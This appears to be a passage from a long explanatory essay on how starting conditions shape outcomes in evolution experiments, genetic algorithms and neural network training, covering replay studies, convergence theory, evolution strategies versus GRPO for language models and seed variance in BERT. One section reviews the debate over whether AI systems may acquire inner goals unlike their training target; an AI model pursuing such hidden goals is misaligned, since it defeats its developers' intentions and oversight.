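All these replay studies chose populations because the outcome had occurred in them, which guarantees that potentiation will rise. Let p_t be the potentiation at generation t, meaning the chance of success by a fixed deadline from the state at that generation. p_t is the average of p_{t+1} over all the ways the next generation could turn out, so potentiation neither rises nor falls on average. In Ferguson and Lalejini's 1,000 populations, it started at about 0.3% and had to rise to 100% in the three that succeeded and fall to zero in the other 997.

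The findings are therefore how sudden the climb was and what else changed at the same time, not the climb itself. The averaging rule also shows how unusual the jump in population A was. If the true chance at generation 38 was 1%, then at most one in 40 possible next generations could have had a chance of 40% or more, since 40% of 1/40 is already 1%. Rerunning that one generation would usually have left the population with about the same chance or a lower one.

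Ferguson and Ofria chose their lineages even more narrowly. Because replays take a lot of computation, they used only the three successful lineages that had reached stable learning in the fewest steps, plus the shortest one that had first gone through error correction. They acknowledge that this could bias the results, and they expect failed lineages to be a better place to look for sudden falls in potentiation. Nobody has yet replayed the 529 populations that got stuck at 75%. Doing so might show when their chances disappeared.

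Replay results also depend on what is restarted. Blount started each replay from a single clone, and Ferguson and Ofria from a single organism, which leaves out the rest of the population and any effect it would have had. Ferguson and Lalejini warn that sampling this way biases the results in consistent ways, and they recommend saving the whole population where possible.

Replays also can't guide a run in progress, because measuring a population's potential by replaying it takes longer than letting the run finish. They need at least one success to work backwards from. If every replay from every starting point fails, the measured potentiation is zero throughout, and the experimenter can't tell which states came closest.

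Ferguson and Lalejini don't know whether an event that was potentiating in one population would be potentiating in another, let alone in a different kind of system. As far as they know, every replay experiment so far has used organisms that reproduce without recombining their genomes. Many genetic algorithms rely on recombination, so the findings may not generalise to them.

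## Why genetic algorithms forget their starting population in theory but often not in practice

In the mathematical theory of genetic algorithms, if mutation can reach every program, the starting population eventually has no effect on which populations the algorithm is likely to produce. This implies that Ferguson and Lalejini's 529 stuck populations would eventually have escaped. The theory is correct, but the escape can take far more generations than anyone could run.

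### A chain of populations

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. A genetic algorithm is a Markov chain if the state is the whole population, because the algorithm builds each generation only from the one before. Vitányi's *A Discipline of Evolutionary Programming* gives the number of possible populations as (n + r − 1)! / (n! (r − 1)!), where n is the number of individuals and r is the number of possible genomes. Ten individuals with ten-bit genomes can form about 3.65 × 10²³ different populations.

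Rudolph (1994), in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, analysed the simplest standard version in this way. Its genomes are strings of l bits. Each generation, the algorithm recombines genomes (crossover), flips each bit with a small probability p (mutation), and draws the next population from the results in proportion to fitness (selection). To turn one genome into another that differs from it in H bits, mutation must flip exactly those bits and leave the rest alone. The probability of this is

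p^H × (1 − p)^(l − H).

That may be tiny, but it is never zero, so any population can turn into any other in a single generation.

If two runs start from different populations, there is at least a small probability δ in every generation that both arrive at the same population. From then on, both have the same probability of reaching any later population. The probability that they have not yet met after t generations is at most (1 − δ)^t, which shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the probability that the algorithm is in any given population therefore approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on where it started. The argument works however small δ is, so it doesn't establish how long the process takes.

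For one model of breeding and death, *Evolution with recombination as a Metropolis-Hastings sampling procedure* (2022) derives these long-run probabilities exactly, and they do not depend on the starting population. The probability of a population is proportional to how often breeding alone would produce it, multiplied by the fitness of every genome in it. If breeding alone would produce two populations equally often, but the product of the fitnesses is twice as large in one, that one will be twice as common.

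### Finding the best solution and keeping it

A genetic algorithm can forget its starting population without ever settling on the best solution. Rudolph defined an algorithm as converging to the global optimum if the probability that its population contains a best possible genome approaches 1. He proved that the standard genetic algorithm never converges in this sense, whatever its starting population. Every population has a long-run probability above zero, including those without a best possible genome, so the algorithm keeps finding and losing one forever.

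The result changes if the program keeps a separate record of the best genome found so far. Rudolph proved that this record converges to the optimum, because the population is certain to reach the best genome eventually and the record never loses it. In his proof the recorded genome does not breed, but many practical algorithms use elitism, which keeps the best individual in the population as a parent. *Enhancing Multi-model Inference with Natural Selection* (2019) proves that these algorithms also have a single long-run distribution and that their populations eventually include the best solution.

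Rudolph thought that knowing an algorithm converges in this sense was "not of practical interest". Checking every genome would also find the best solution in finite time, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible genomes of 100 bits.

Schmitt, Nehaniv and Fujii (1998), in *Linear analysis of genetic algorithms*, proved that when mutation is rare, a genetic algorithm eventually spends most of its time in uniform populations, in which all individuals are identical. This is true however often crossover happens. The long-run distribution therefore does not describe a population that keeps moving around.

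Vitányi illustrates what this means for a single run with a population of two individuals, each of type 0 or 1, and no selection. A mixed population becomes {0, 0} with probability 1/4, becomes {1, 1} with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays mixed. A uniform population changes with probability 4ε, where ε is very small. When it changes, it is equally likely to become mixed or to become the opposite uniform population. In the long run, {0, 0} and {1, 1} are equally likely from any starting population.

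Each generation multiplies the gap between the probabilities of {0, 0} and {1, 1} by 1 − 6ε. If ε is one in a million, a run that began at {0, 0} still has a 97% chance of being there after 10,000 generations. After a million generations the chance is 50.1%, so the starting population hardly matters.

Vitányi was mainly concerned with theories that follow the average of all possible runs. If the population starts mixed, the average share of 0s is one half in every generation, yet after ten generations the population in almost every actual run is all 0s or all 1s.

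### Twenty-six million generations

The same problem arises on a fitness landscape with a valley. Suppose that genomes have 100 bits and each bit flips with probability 1/100, so an offspring has one mutation on average. The whole population is on a peak, and the nearest better genome differs from it in five particular bits. By Rudolph's formula, the probability that an offspring makes this jump is

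(0.01)⁵ × (0.99)⁹⁵ ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹.

On average, the algorithm needs about 26 billion offspring to make the jump, or 26 million generations of 1,000 offspring each. Each additional bit that must flip at the same time multiplies the wait by 99.

| Bits that must change together | Average number of offspring | Generations of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | Less than 1 |
| 2 | 27,000 | 27 |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 2,700 |
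| 4 | 260 million | 260,000 |
| 5 | 26 billion | 26 million |

This calculation assumes that genomes with only some of the five changes leave no descendants and that crossover doesn't help. If each change were useful on its own, the population could make five single-bit steps, each of which would arise within a generation or so and then need time to spread. If the intermediate genomes were only slightly harmful, some would survive for a while, and the total wait would be between these two waits.

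The wait can also be shorter during a selective sweep, when a fitter type spreads through the population. Ferguson and Lalejini describe replay experiments on these sweeps. Selection is temporarily weaker at the leading edge of the sweep, probably because even a damaged copy of the new type can outcompete the old one. That makes a valley easier to cross. Ferguson (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*, calls this effect adaptive momentum. A population that has been on one peak for a long time would not benefit from it.

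Raising the mutation rate has limited benefit. The best rate for a five-bit jump is 5/100, which shortens the average wait to about 420,000 generations. But at that rate only one offspring in 170 would be an exact copy of its parent, so the population would have difficulty keeping improvements.

A larger population makes the jump in fewer generations but needs just as many offspring. *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with ranking selection* (2014) describes a similar trade-off. A population that is too small is very unlikely to find the best solution, while one that is too large evolves slowly and requires too many fitness evaluations. The paper also criticises some earlier convergence proofs for letting the mutation rate shrink to zero and selection strength grow without limit. It calls those settings "irrelevant in practice" because nobody would use them to run an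 efficient genetic algorithm.

### How one founder takes over

Selection can quickly bring a whole population onto one peak. In tournament selection, a common method, the algorithm picks each parent by drawing two individuals at random and keeping the fitter one. A parent then lacks the best genome only if both contestants lack it. If a share x of the population has that genome, the share without it falls from 1 − x to (1 − x)² in one generation and to (1 − x)^(2^t) after t generations. If one individual in a population of 1,000 starts with the best genome, the expected number without it falls below one after 13 generations, which is called the takeover time. For a population of 10,000, the takeover time is about 17 generations. These figures ignore mutation, crossover and the risk that the first copy dies out by chance.

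After a takeover, crossover can't produce new genotypes. Crossing 11000 with 00111 can produce 11111, but crossing 11000 with itself only produces 11000. If every individual has a 0 at the same position, only mutation can put a 1 there.

When a population loses its diversity before it has found a good solution, specialists call it premature convergence. This kind of convergence happens within one population, and it often makes separate populations less likely to reach the same outcome, because each may become uniform on a different peak.

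A takeover also means that most founders leave no trace within a few generations, while one may influence everything that follows. How much the starting population matters therefore depends largely on whether a different one would have produced a similar winner.

### Experiments with different starting populations

Engineers have studied this question for practical reasons, since they can choose the starting population. They often add solutions that are already fairly good, which is called seeding. Ferguson counts two of these engineering studies as research on historical contingency, although neither was presented that way. They are *Incorporating expert knowledge in evolutionary search* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009), a study of seeding methods, and *Initialization strategies and diversity in evolutionary timetabling* (Burke, Newall and Weare, 1998).

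Burke and colleagues found that seeding with timetables built by simple rules could substantially improve the results, but warned that very similar seeds may lead to a worse final timetable because diversity is lost. *A New Initialisation Method for Examination Timetabling Heuristics* reports a method that produced better and more diverse starting timetables than the alternatives, as well as better final results. The comparison doesn't show how much quality and diversity each contributed to the improvement.

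A population's starting point can even determine whether it improves at all. *Genetic Algorithms for Evolution of QWOP Gaits* (2023) evolved ways of running in QWOP, a browser game in which the player controls a runner's thighs and calves separately. Populations that began with random gaits reached an average best fitness of 1.04, no better than where they started. Drawing better starting gaits from a pool of 50 or 250 random ones made no difference, with averages of 1.02 and 1.0. With a pool of 500, the average rose to 34.92. A larger pool is more likely to contain a rare gait that selection can improve, which may explain the sudden change. But populations from a pool of 1,000 often got stuck and did no better than those from the pool of 500.

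Other experiments have found that the choice of starting population has almost no effect. Ahmad and Helmuth (2018), in *A Comparison of Semantic-Based Initialization Methods for Genetic Programming*, evolved programs to solve five problems from introductory computer science textbooks. They compared random starting populations with three alternatives. One ensured that every program made a different pattern of errors, and the other two selected promising programs from random pools of 100. Each run had a population of 1,000 programs and up to 300 generations, reduced to account for the computing time spent preparing the starting population. The table shows how many runs out of 100 solved each problem.

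| Problem | Random | Chosen by lexicase selection | All errors different | Not beaten on every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count odds | 8 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Double letters | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Replace space with newline | 51 | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| String lengths backwards | 66 | 68 | 62 | 61 |
| Syllables | 18 | 20 | 19 | 18 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. With 100 runs per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points on a single problem, but the totals are also close, at 149, 150, 150 and 138 out of 500.

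Diversity fell steeply in the first generation, even in populations in which every program was different at the start. Ahmad and Helmuth think a few programs took over almost at once, and that selection then rebuilt diversity over the next 10 to 20 generations. They used lexicase selection, which maintains diversity well, and warn that the starting population might matter more with another selection method.

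Kammerer, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Population Initialization Methods for Genetic Programming-based Symbolic Regression*, reached a similar result when evolving formulas to fit data. They compared three random methods of generating the starting population with a method that used small formulas already optimised by an exhaustive search. On 12 synthetic problems and one real dataset, they found no significant differences in the accuracy or complexity of the final formulas. The optimised start gave an advantage that disappeared after a few generations. They limit this conclusion to starting populations of similar diversity.

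These two studies show that the method used to create the starting population made little difference, but they don't show that each run forgot its own starting population. About half of Ahmad and Helmuth's runs succeeded at replacing spaces with newlines, and some of those may have begun with an unusually promising program. Testing this would require several runs from each of many starting populations, as in the maltose experiment.

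Seeding can also improve the average run but worsen the best one. *Inoculation to initialise evolutionary search*, which tested seeding on industrial and commercial problems, reports that seeding improved average quality and running time, but that the best solution from a set of runs often got worse as the starting populations became less diverse. Suppose three runs from random starts score 60, 75 and 95, while three from similar seeds score 81, 82 and 83. Seeding raises the average from about 77 to 82 but lowers the best score from 95 to 83, so someone who needs only one good solution would prefer the random starts.

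A single excellent seed can keep a population from finding better solutions. *Automating the Design of Multigrid Methods with Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2023) warns that the descendants of seeds may quickly take over, and recommends including enough random individuals to reduce the risk. That may not work if the seed is far better than the rest. *A Search for Improved Performance in Regular Expressions* (2017) started from a working text-search pattern and tried to evolve a faster one. It suggests that random individuals around such a seed add noise and may make it even harder to escape the seed's local optimum.

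### Weakening the effect of the start

The simplest remedy is to restart with a new random population. Vitányi argues for many short runs instead of one long one. In his two-type example, with ε at one in a million, a single run of 10,000 generations from a mixed population will probably reach only one of the two uniform populations. A thousand runs of ten generations take the same amount of computation and will reach both about equally often. Each run still depends on its starting population, but the overall result no longer depends on a single start. Restarting can take a lot of computation, though. At the success rate in Ferguson and Lalejini's experiment, three in 1,000, an experimenter would need about 1,000 new runs for a 95% chance of at least one more perfect solution.

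Another approach divides the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange individuals, so a genome can take over one island without immediately taking over the others. If each of ten islands has an independent 10% chance of reaching the best peak, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Frequent exchange would remove this benefit, because the islands would behave like a single population. Without any exchange, solutions found on different islands could not be combined. In the experiment by Cicala and colleagues, populations solved harder tasks only when some programs could move between niches.

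Some selection methods reward being different. To choose each parent, lexicase selection goes through the test cases one at a time in a new random order, each time discarding every candidate that does worse than the best remaining one. The last candidate left becomes the parent. A program that is excellent on a few tests and poor on the rest can still reproduce if those tests come first. Fitness sharing divides an individual's score by the number of similar individuals. If one peak is worth 10 and another 6, a population of 1,000 is in balance with 625 individuals on the first and 375 on the second, since 10/625 = 6/375. The lower peak stays occupied, which is useful if the route to an even higher one starts there.

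Finally, a change of task can free a population from a local peak. In the three-mutation example from the first section, a population with only C is stuck at a fitness of 1.20. If the scoring changed for a while so that A and C together were worth 1.25, the population could gain A and then B. It would keep all three mutations after the old scoring returned, because together they are worth 1.50. However, *Effects of Experience Bias When Seeding with Prior Results* warns that a population seeded with solutions to an earlier task can get trapped in new local optima if the new task is different enough. It also notes that it is hard to tell in advance how different is different enough.

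### Forgetting in the limit and forgetting within a run

A genetic algorithm forgets its starting population in the limit if the effect of that population shrinks to zero as the number of generations grows without bound. Mutation that can reach every genome guarantees this. The algorithm forgets within a run if the effect is already small when the run stops, which depends on how long the run is compared with the time needed for forgetting. Forgetting can take far longer than a run lasts. Ahmad and Helmuth's runs lasted at most 300 generations, while the five-bit valley takes 26 million generations to cross.

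Vitányi wanted to close this gap by designing genetic algorithms that are "rapidly mixing", meaning that they come close to their long-run distribution after visiting only a tiny fraction of the possible populations. He showed that this works on a toy problem with many good solutions, but he had no example that solved a difficult problem. Without a guarantee of rapid mixing, researchers have to measure whether a run has forgotten its start for each problem and run length. The answer may also differ for neural networks, in which regions of low loss are often connected rather than separated by areas of high loss.

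## How gradient training differs from evolution

A population in a genetic algorithm may go millions of generations before a mutation takes it across a fitness valley. Gradient training doesn't depend on lucky mutations, because it calculates how to change every weight. Several other differences make the starting point more important in gradient training, although this one might seem to make it less important.

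### The comparison part by part

Mutations occur whether or not they help, and selection then favors the ones that do. A gradient step moves down the slope of the loss. Take a network with a single weight w and the loss L = (w² − 1)², which is zero at w = 1 and w = −1 and rises to 1 between them. Its gradient is 4w(w² − 1). With a step size of 0.1, training that starts at w = 0.1 moves to 0.1396 and eventually settles at 1, while training that starts at −0.1 settles at −1. Every rerun from the same weight ends in the same place, as in the greedy walk on the three-mutation landscape. Following the gradient therefore makes reruns from the same start more alike, but the outcome still depends on the start. In practice, training also involves some randomness, such as the order of the data, so runs with different seeds differ.

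An evolving population can contain several types at once, and a type that is less fit now may still be there when conditions change. A training run has only one set of weights. If it heads towards one of two solutions, nothing preserves the other, so the starting point should matter more than it does in evolution. Developers can reduce this effect by saving copies of the weights during training, much as Lenski froze his bacteria, or by training several models and keeping the best, though large models are too expensive to train many times.

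A language model has far more weights than an Avida organism has instructions, which has two opposite effects on how much the starting point matters. More weights provide more ways around an obstacle, so the starting point should matter less to how low the loss gets. But they also leave many directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, show that in an idealised model, gradient descent leaves the weights at their initial values in these directions, while a method based on random changes drifts. A neutral trait can therefore drift away from the founder's version during evolution, while the corresponding part of a network may not change at all. Real training is noisier, and developers often shrink all the weights slightly at each step, so the starting values don't persist perfectly.

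Evolution selects for reproduction, which depends on everything an organism does in its environment and often on its competitors. Gradient training minimises a loss, which measures performance on data that someone has chosen. Other models don't usually affect the loss, so separate runs on the same data have the same target, which should make the resulting models more alike. However, the loss puts no direct pressure on behaviour that the data does not test, so the effects of a model's starting point can persist in that behaviour. Pretraining probably leaves less behaviour untested than post-training does, because it uses a much wider range of text.

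Developers can also change the training target. If they notice a bad habit, they can collect examples of it and penalise it, which should make the model's starting point matter less. This only works for habits they notice. The present model may also influence what they train next, especially if AI systems help to choose the changes. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, points out that research has its own lineage, in which network designs and training methods persist from one paper to the next. He warns that following trends can leave researchers stuck at a local optimum. An early choice could therefore persist across many models even if the initial weights of each training run had no lasting effect.

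Finally, a training run ends when its budget runs out, often after developers have reduced the step size to almost nothing, whereas evolution continues as long as something survives. The finished model therefore keeps effects of its starting point that would have faded with ten times more training.

These differences suggest that a network's starting point should have less effect on the loss it reaches than on behaviour the loss doesn't measure.

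### Estimating a gradient from random changes

Random variation can also approximate a gradient. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, make randomly altered copies of a set of weights, score each copy, and move the original towards the alterations that scored well. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the standard estimator as

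g = (1 / (Nσ)) × Σᵢ Rᵢεᵢ

N is the number of altered copies. Copy i has weights θ + σεᵢ, where θ is the original weights and σ sets the size of the alterations. The term εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rᵢ is the reward that copy i earns. Multiplying εᵢ by Rᵢ gives more influence to alterations that scored well, and dividing the sum by N averages over the copies. Dividing by σ converts the result into a change in reward per unit change in weight.

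For example, suppose a network has one weight and its reward rises by 3 for each unit increase in that weight. With σ = 0.1, two copies with ε = 1 and ε = −1 might score 10.3 and 9.7. The estimate is (10.3 − 9.7) / (2 × 0.1) = 3, which is the correct slope.

If F(θ) is the expected reward, the average value of the estimator is the gradient of a smoothed version of it:

F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

This is the average reward of all possible altered copies around θ. Smoothing can remove a valley. Smoothing the loss (w² − 1)² gives w⁴ + (6σ² − 2)w² plus a constant. With σ = 0.1, there are still two low points, at about w = 0.985 and w = −0.985. Once σ exceeds about 0.58, they merge into one at w = 0, and training ends there wherever it starts. But w = 0 is the top of the barrier in the original loss, so it is a poor solution to the original problem.

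Smoothing makes almost no difference when the alterations are small enough. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove that the average step approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights, d, increases, if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d and the reward meets certain conditions. For four billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000016. Hoy and colleagues used σ = 0.0015 in their language-model experiment, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their steps were close to the gradient.

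Evolution strategies are only partly evolutionary. They test randomly altered copies of a model's weights, but the copies leave no descendants, and a single set of weights continues to the next step. The method therefore combines evolution's random variation with the single trajectory of gradient training. Comparing it with a gradient method from the same starting weights gives some idea of how the source of variation affects the result.

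### Language models trained both ways

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to use evolution strategies to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. They used only 30 altered copies of the model per step. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 = 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the method with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised average accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better of two versions of GRPO.

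Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* and found GRPO slightly ahead on most tasks. The table gives the Countdown accuracy of the two models tested in both studies, using the better GRPO result from the first study.

| Model | Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues | GRPO, Qiu and colleagues | Evolution strategies, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, Abdi and colleagues |
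|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The GRPO results differ much more between the studies than the evolution strategies results do. The large advantage that Qiu and colleagues reported for evolution strategies may therefore depend mostly on how they ran GRPO. In a separate task that rewarded short answers, their evolution strategies were also more consistent across four runs with different seeds. The standard deviation of the reward was at most 0.008, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

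Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch this way, with up to 1,048,576 altered copies per step. It predicted text somewhat better than a gradient-trained model of similar dimensions (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better), but training it took about 180 times as much processor time. The two models had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

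Evolution strategies and GRPO can produce similar scores while changing a model very differently, which is the most useful result for the question of starting points. Hoy and colleagues trained copies of one four-billion-weight model with each method. In single-task training on Countdown, the copies reached almost the same accuracy, 75.1% with 100 steps of evolution strategies and 74.5% with GRPO. But when Countdown was the first of four tasks in a sequence, evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO did.

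Almost all of that extra distance is random drift. In practice, experimenters replace each reward with its distance from the average of the N copies, in standard deviations, and multiply the averaged alterations by a step size α. If the reward were completely flat, each weight would then take a random step with variance α²/N. Over T steps and d weights, the expected squared distance is

α²Td / N

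With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, this is 7,500, and its square root is 86.6. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28.

Researchers disagree about how much damage this drift does. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Under evolution strategies, the HellaSwag score kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off, and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, it was stable. In the four-task sequence, Hoy and colleagues found that under evolution strategies, general knowledge fell by 3.7 percentage points and instruction-following rose by 2.2. Under GRPO, general knowledge rose by 0.8 points and instruction-following fell by 1.3.

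Ba and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO but mostly preserved abilities outside the training task. Resetting most of the changed weights to their original values had little effect on the trained task. Ba and colleagues attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues found to overfitting, since that study used only 200 training examples and tested one other ability. That is plausible, and it means distance in weights is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed.

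In 15 of 18 comparisons by Ba and colleagues, GRPO also made a model less likely than before training to get at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. The same was true for 32 attempts. The model's accuracy on a single attempt had usually improved, so it seems to have concentrated on fewer kinds of answer. Evolution strategies improved both single-attempt and multiple-attempt success on average.

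The two methods reached similar scores on the abilities they trained but affected other abilities differently. This resembles the maltose experiment, in which fitness largely converged but cell size did not.

### Ways around a valley

Adding a second weight, v, to the one-weight example shows why valleys may matter less in large networks. Suppose the loss is now (w² + v² − 1)². There is still a barrier on the straight line between the solutions at w = 1 and w = −1, with v = 0, but the loss is zero everywhere on a circle through both, which gives a path around the barrier. A point is a true trap only if the loss rises in every direction from it, and each additional weight adds a direction in which the loss might not rise.

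Separate training runs of large networks often find solutions that are connected by low-loss paths, though these paths may have to curve. Hoy and colleagues tested the simplest case, a straight line between the weights produced by evolution strategies and by GRPO. They mixed the two sets of weights in proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%, and accuracy stayed close to or above the level expected from the endpoints, even though the two methods had changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions. Both models came from the same pretrained model, so the result is limited evidence about starting points. Comparing networks that start from different random weights would be a harder test.

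Training also won't necessarily follow a path that connects two solutions. In the two-weight example, the gradient always points directly towards or away from the centre of the circle. Training with small steps therefore scales both weights by the same factor, so a run that starts to the right of the centre finishes on the right. The start no longer affects the final loss, but it alone determines where on the circle the run ends. Random changes, by contrast, would slowly move the weights around the circle.

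Where a training run ends can affect how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Suppose the model refuses some new request if w is positive and complies if w is negative. Both solutions have zero loss, and a zero-loss path connects them. Training loss doesn't differ between them because the training data contains nothing like the new request.

Hoy and colleagues found measurable differences of this kind when they compared each model's distribution of answers before and after every training stage. When they trained on mathematics, answers to chemistry questions shifted by a median of 0.31 under evolution strategies and 0.01 under GRPO, on a scale where zero means no change. Low-loss paths are therefore good evidence that a network isn't trapped at a poor score, but they can't show that connected networks have the same values.

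### Learning within a lifetime

In nature, evolution also produces organisms that learn. In *The Effects of Learning on the Roles of Chance, History and Adaptation*, Braught and Dean (2007) evolved simple neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes. They measured the networks' fitness before learning (innate fitness) and after learning (learned fitness).

When learning carried no fitness penalty, it reduced the contributions of adaptation, chance and history to learned fitness, but increased or did not change their contributions to innate fitness. When learning did carry a penalty, adaptation contributed more to innate fitness, while chance and history contributed less to both innate and learned fitness.

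An invented example suggests why. Three networks start with scores of 2, 4 and 6, and learning brings them all to about 9. If learning carries no fitness penalty, the networks end up almost equally fit, so their innate differences can persist. If it does carry a penalty, networks that need less learning have an advantage, and selection acts on the innate differences again. Ferguson connects the result to the Baldwin effect, in which learning influences how a population's inherited traits evolve.

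Post-training might hide differences between pretrained language models in a similar way. If several models learn to pass the same tests, their scores may be a poor guide to what each would do in an untested situation or after further training. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, since its networks were simple and their inherited traits came from selection, not gradient training.

### The dispute over human evolution

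In a separate argument, some writers use human evolution to predict what goals AI systems will have. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people want many other things and use contraception. These writers infer that an AI system's goals could differ just as much from its training target. One speaker in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this argument, predicts that the target "will bear no resemblance to the inner goals of the resulting superintelligence". The other, Simplicia, objects that this contradicts experience, because developers already train systems for very specific tasks.

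*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that evolution and gradient training differ too much for evolution to be evidence of a "sharp left turn", a predicted jump in AI capabilities during which methods for keeping systems aligned with human intentions stop working. Evolution changes genes that build brains, and the brains then learn for themselves. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation. Most of that learning is lost when the person dies, and evolution then adjusts the genes slightly. Gradient training changes the network itself at every step.

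Pope also rejects the idea that humans were trained in an ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. Each person learns from scratch, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs on different data. Differences in their behaviour therefore don't show how one trained system would behave in new circumstances. He thinks learning within a human lifetime is a much better comparison for AI training.

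*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's further claim that, once we understand the mechanism behind one episode and see that it doesn't apply to AI, we shouldn't cite evolution at all. It argues that this standard would make us discard most arguments from comparable cases. *Evolution Solved Alignment* disputes that evolution failed at alignment, since human intelligence enormously increased our reproductive success. It argues that if intelligent species commonly abandoned reproduction, we should find traces of earlier ones that died out. But the absence of such traces is weak evidence, because few species seem to have come close to human technology.

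Pope makes a strong case against using the gap between genes and human desires to predict the size of a similar gap in AI systems. His rule against citing evolution seems too strict, since a different mechanism could produce a similar result, but anyone who makes the comparison needs to identify a mechanism that AI training shares. His objection also doesn't show that trained systems will have the intended goals. The two-weight example has no second level of learning, yet its loss doesn't determine behaviour in a new situation.

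The experiments on bacteria and digital organisms support a narrower comparison, which doesn't depend on who is right about human evolution. Researchers can use the same methods to test whether the outcome of any process they can restart depends on its starting point. The experiments also suggest mechanisms to look for in neural networks, but each needs its own test there.

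## Random seeds, initial weights and data order in neural networks

Training a neural network again is much easier than repeating an evolution experiment with bacteria. A developer can retrain the network with a different random seed, a number that determines the computer's random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the training data. Comparing the resulting models shows how much those choices matter.

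### Path dependence

If training is highly path-dependent, a small change to the procedure can significantly alter how the finished model behaves in situations unlike its training data, whereas if path dependence is low, almost all runs produce models that behave in much the same way.

High path dependence would make it more useful to examine a model partway through training, when it is simpler, because whatever researchers found would probably still be there at the end. They could also correct a bad tendency early and expect the correction to last. But a company that wanted to reproduce another company's safe model would have to copy the training procedure very closely.

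Low path dependence would make outcomes more consistent across companies, and researchers might be able to predict a finished model without following every stage of its training. But early tests could be useless, because later training might replace whatever they examined.

How much a model's training path matters may differ between training procedures. Most of the experiments so far fit the view that the path has little effect on the loss a model reaches and more effect on its specific behaviours.

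### One hundred copies of BERT

The clearest early evidence comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on standard test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs of sentences in which the subject and object swap places. For example, if the doctor visited the lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer visited the doctor.

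All the copies started from the same pretrained model. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they differed only in the random initial weights of the output layer and the random grouping of the training data. The copies that performed worst seem to have relied only on which words the sentences contained, while the more successful ones used syntax.

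An invented example shows how such a difference can arise and persist. Suppose a network gives weight a to shared words and weight b to word order, and both cues always point to the right answer in the training data. The network fits the data perfectly when a + b = 1. The gradient is the same for both weights, so training raises them equally. A network that starts with a = 0.6 and b = 0 ends with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, while one that starts with a = 0 and b = 0.6 ends with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. Both now have zero loss, so further training doesn't change either one. When the cues conflict, each network follows the cue it weights more heavily. Machine-learning researchers call a task like this underspecified, because the data doesn't determine which solution the network learns.

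According to *Understanding the Inner Workings*, Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the syntax-using copies and the word-matching copies lie in separate low-loss regions. Low-loss paths often connect separately trained networks, but apparently not these two groups. More training on the same data would therefore probably not switch a copy from one strategy to the other.

Even the score on ordinary test questions can depend heavily on the seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Part of this spread arose because the test questions happened to suit some runs better than others. Without that part, the standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the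 larger, so the true variance between runs was about 100 times as large for the larger model ((2.08 / 0.21)² ≈ 98). Stable test scores are common, but they depend on the model and on how developers train it.

### Fifty language models trained from scratch

The BERT copies all started from one pretrained model, so they resemble replicates of a single ancestor. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined how much pretraining itself varies by comparing 50 language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, all trained on the same large collection of English text. Each seed changed both the initial weights and how the text was divided into batches. The paper cites earlier work, including a study by D'Amour and colleagues, in which slight random variations led to substantially different results.

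Models of the same size trained with different seeds had very similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, and these were also the only runs in which the training loss spiked.

The models agreed much less on individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

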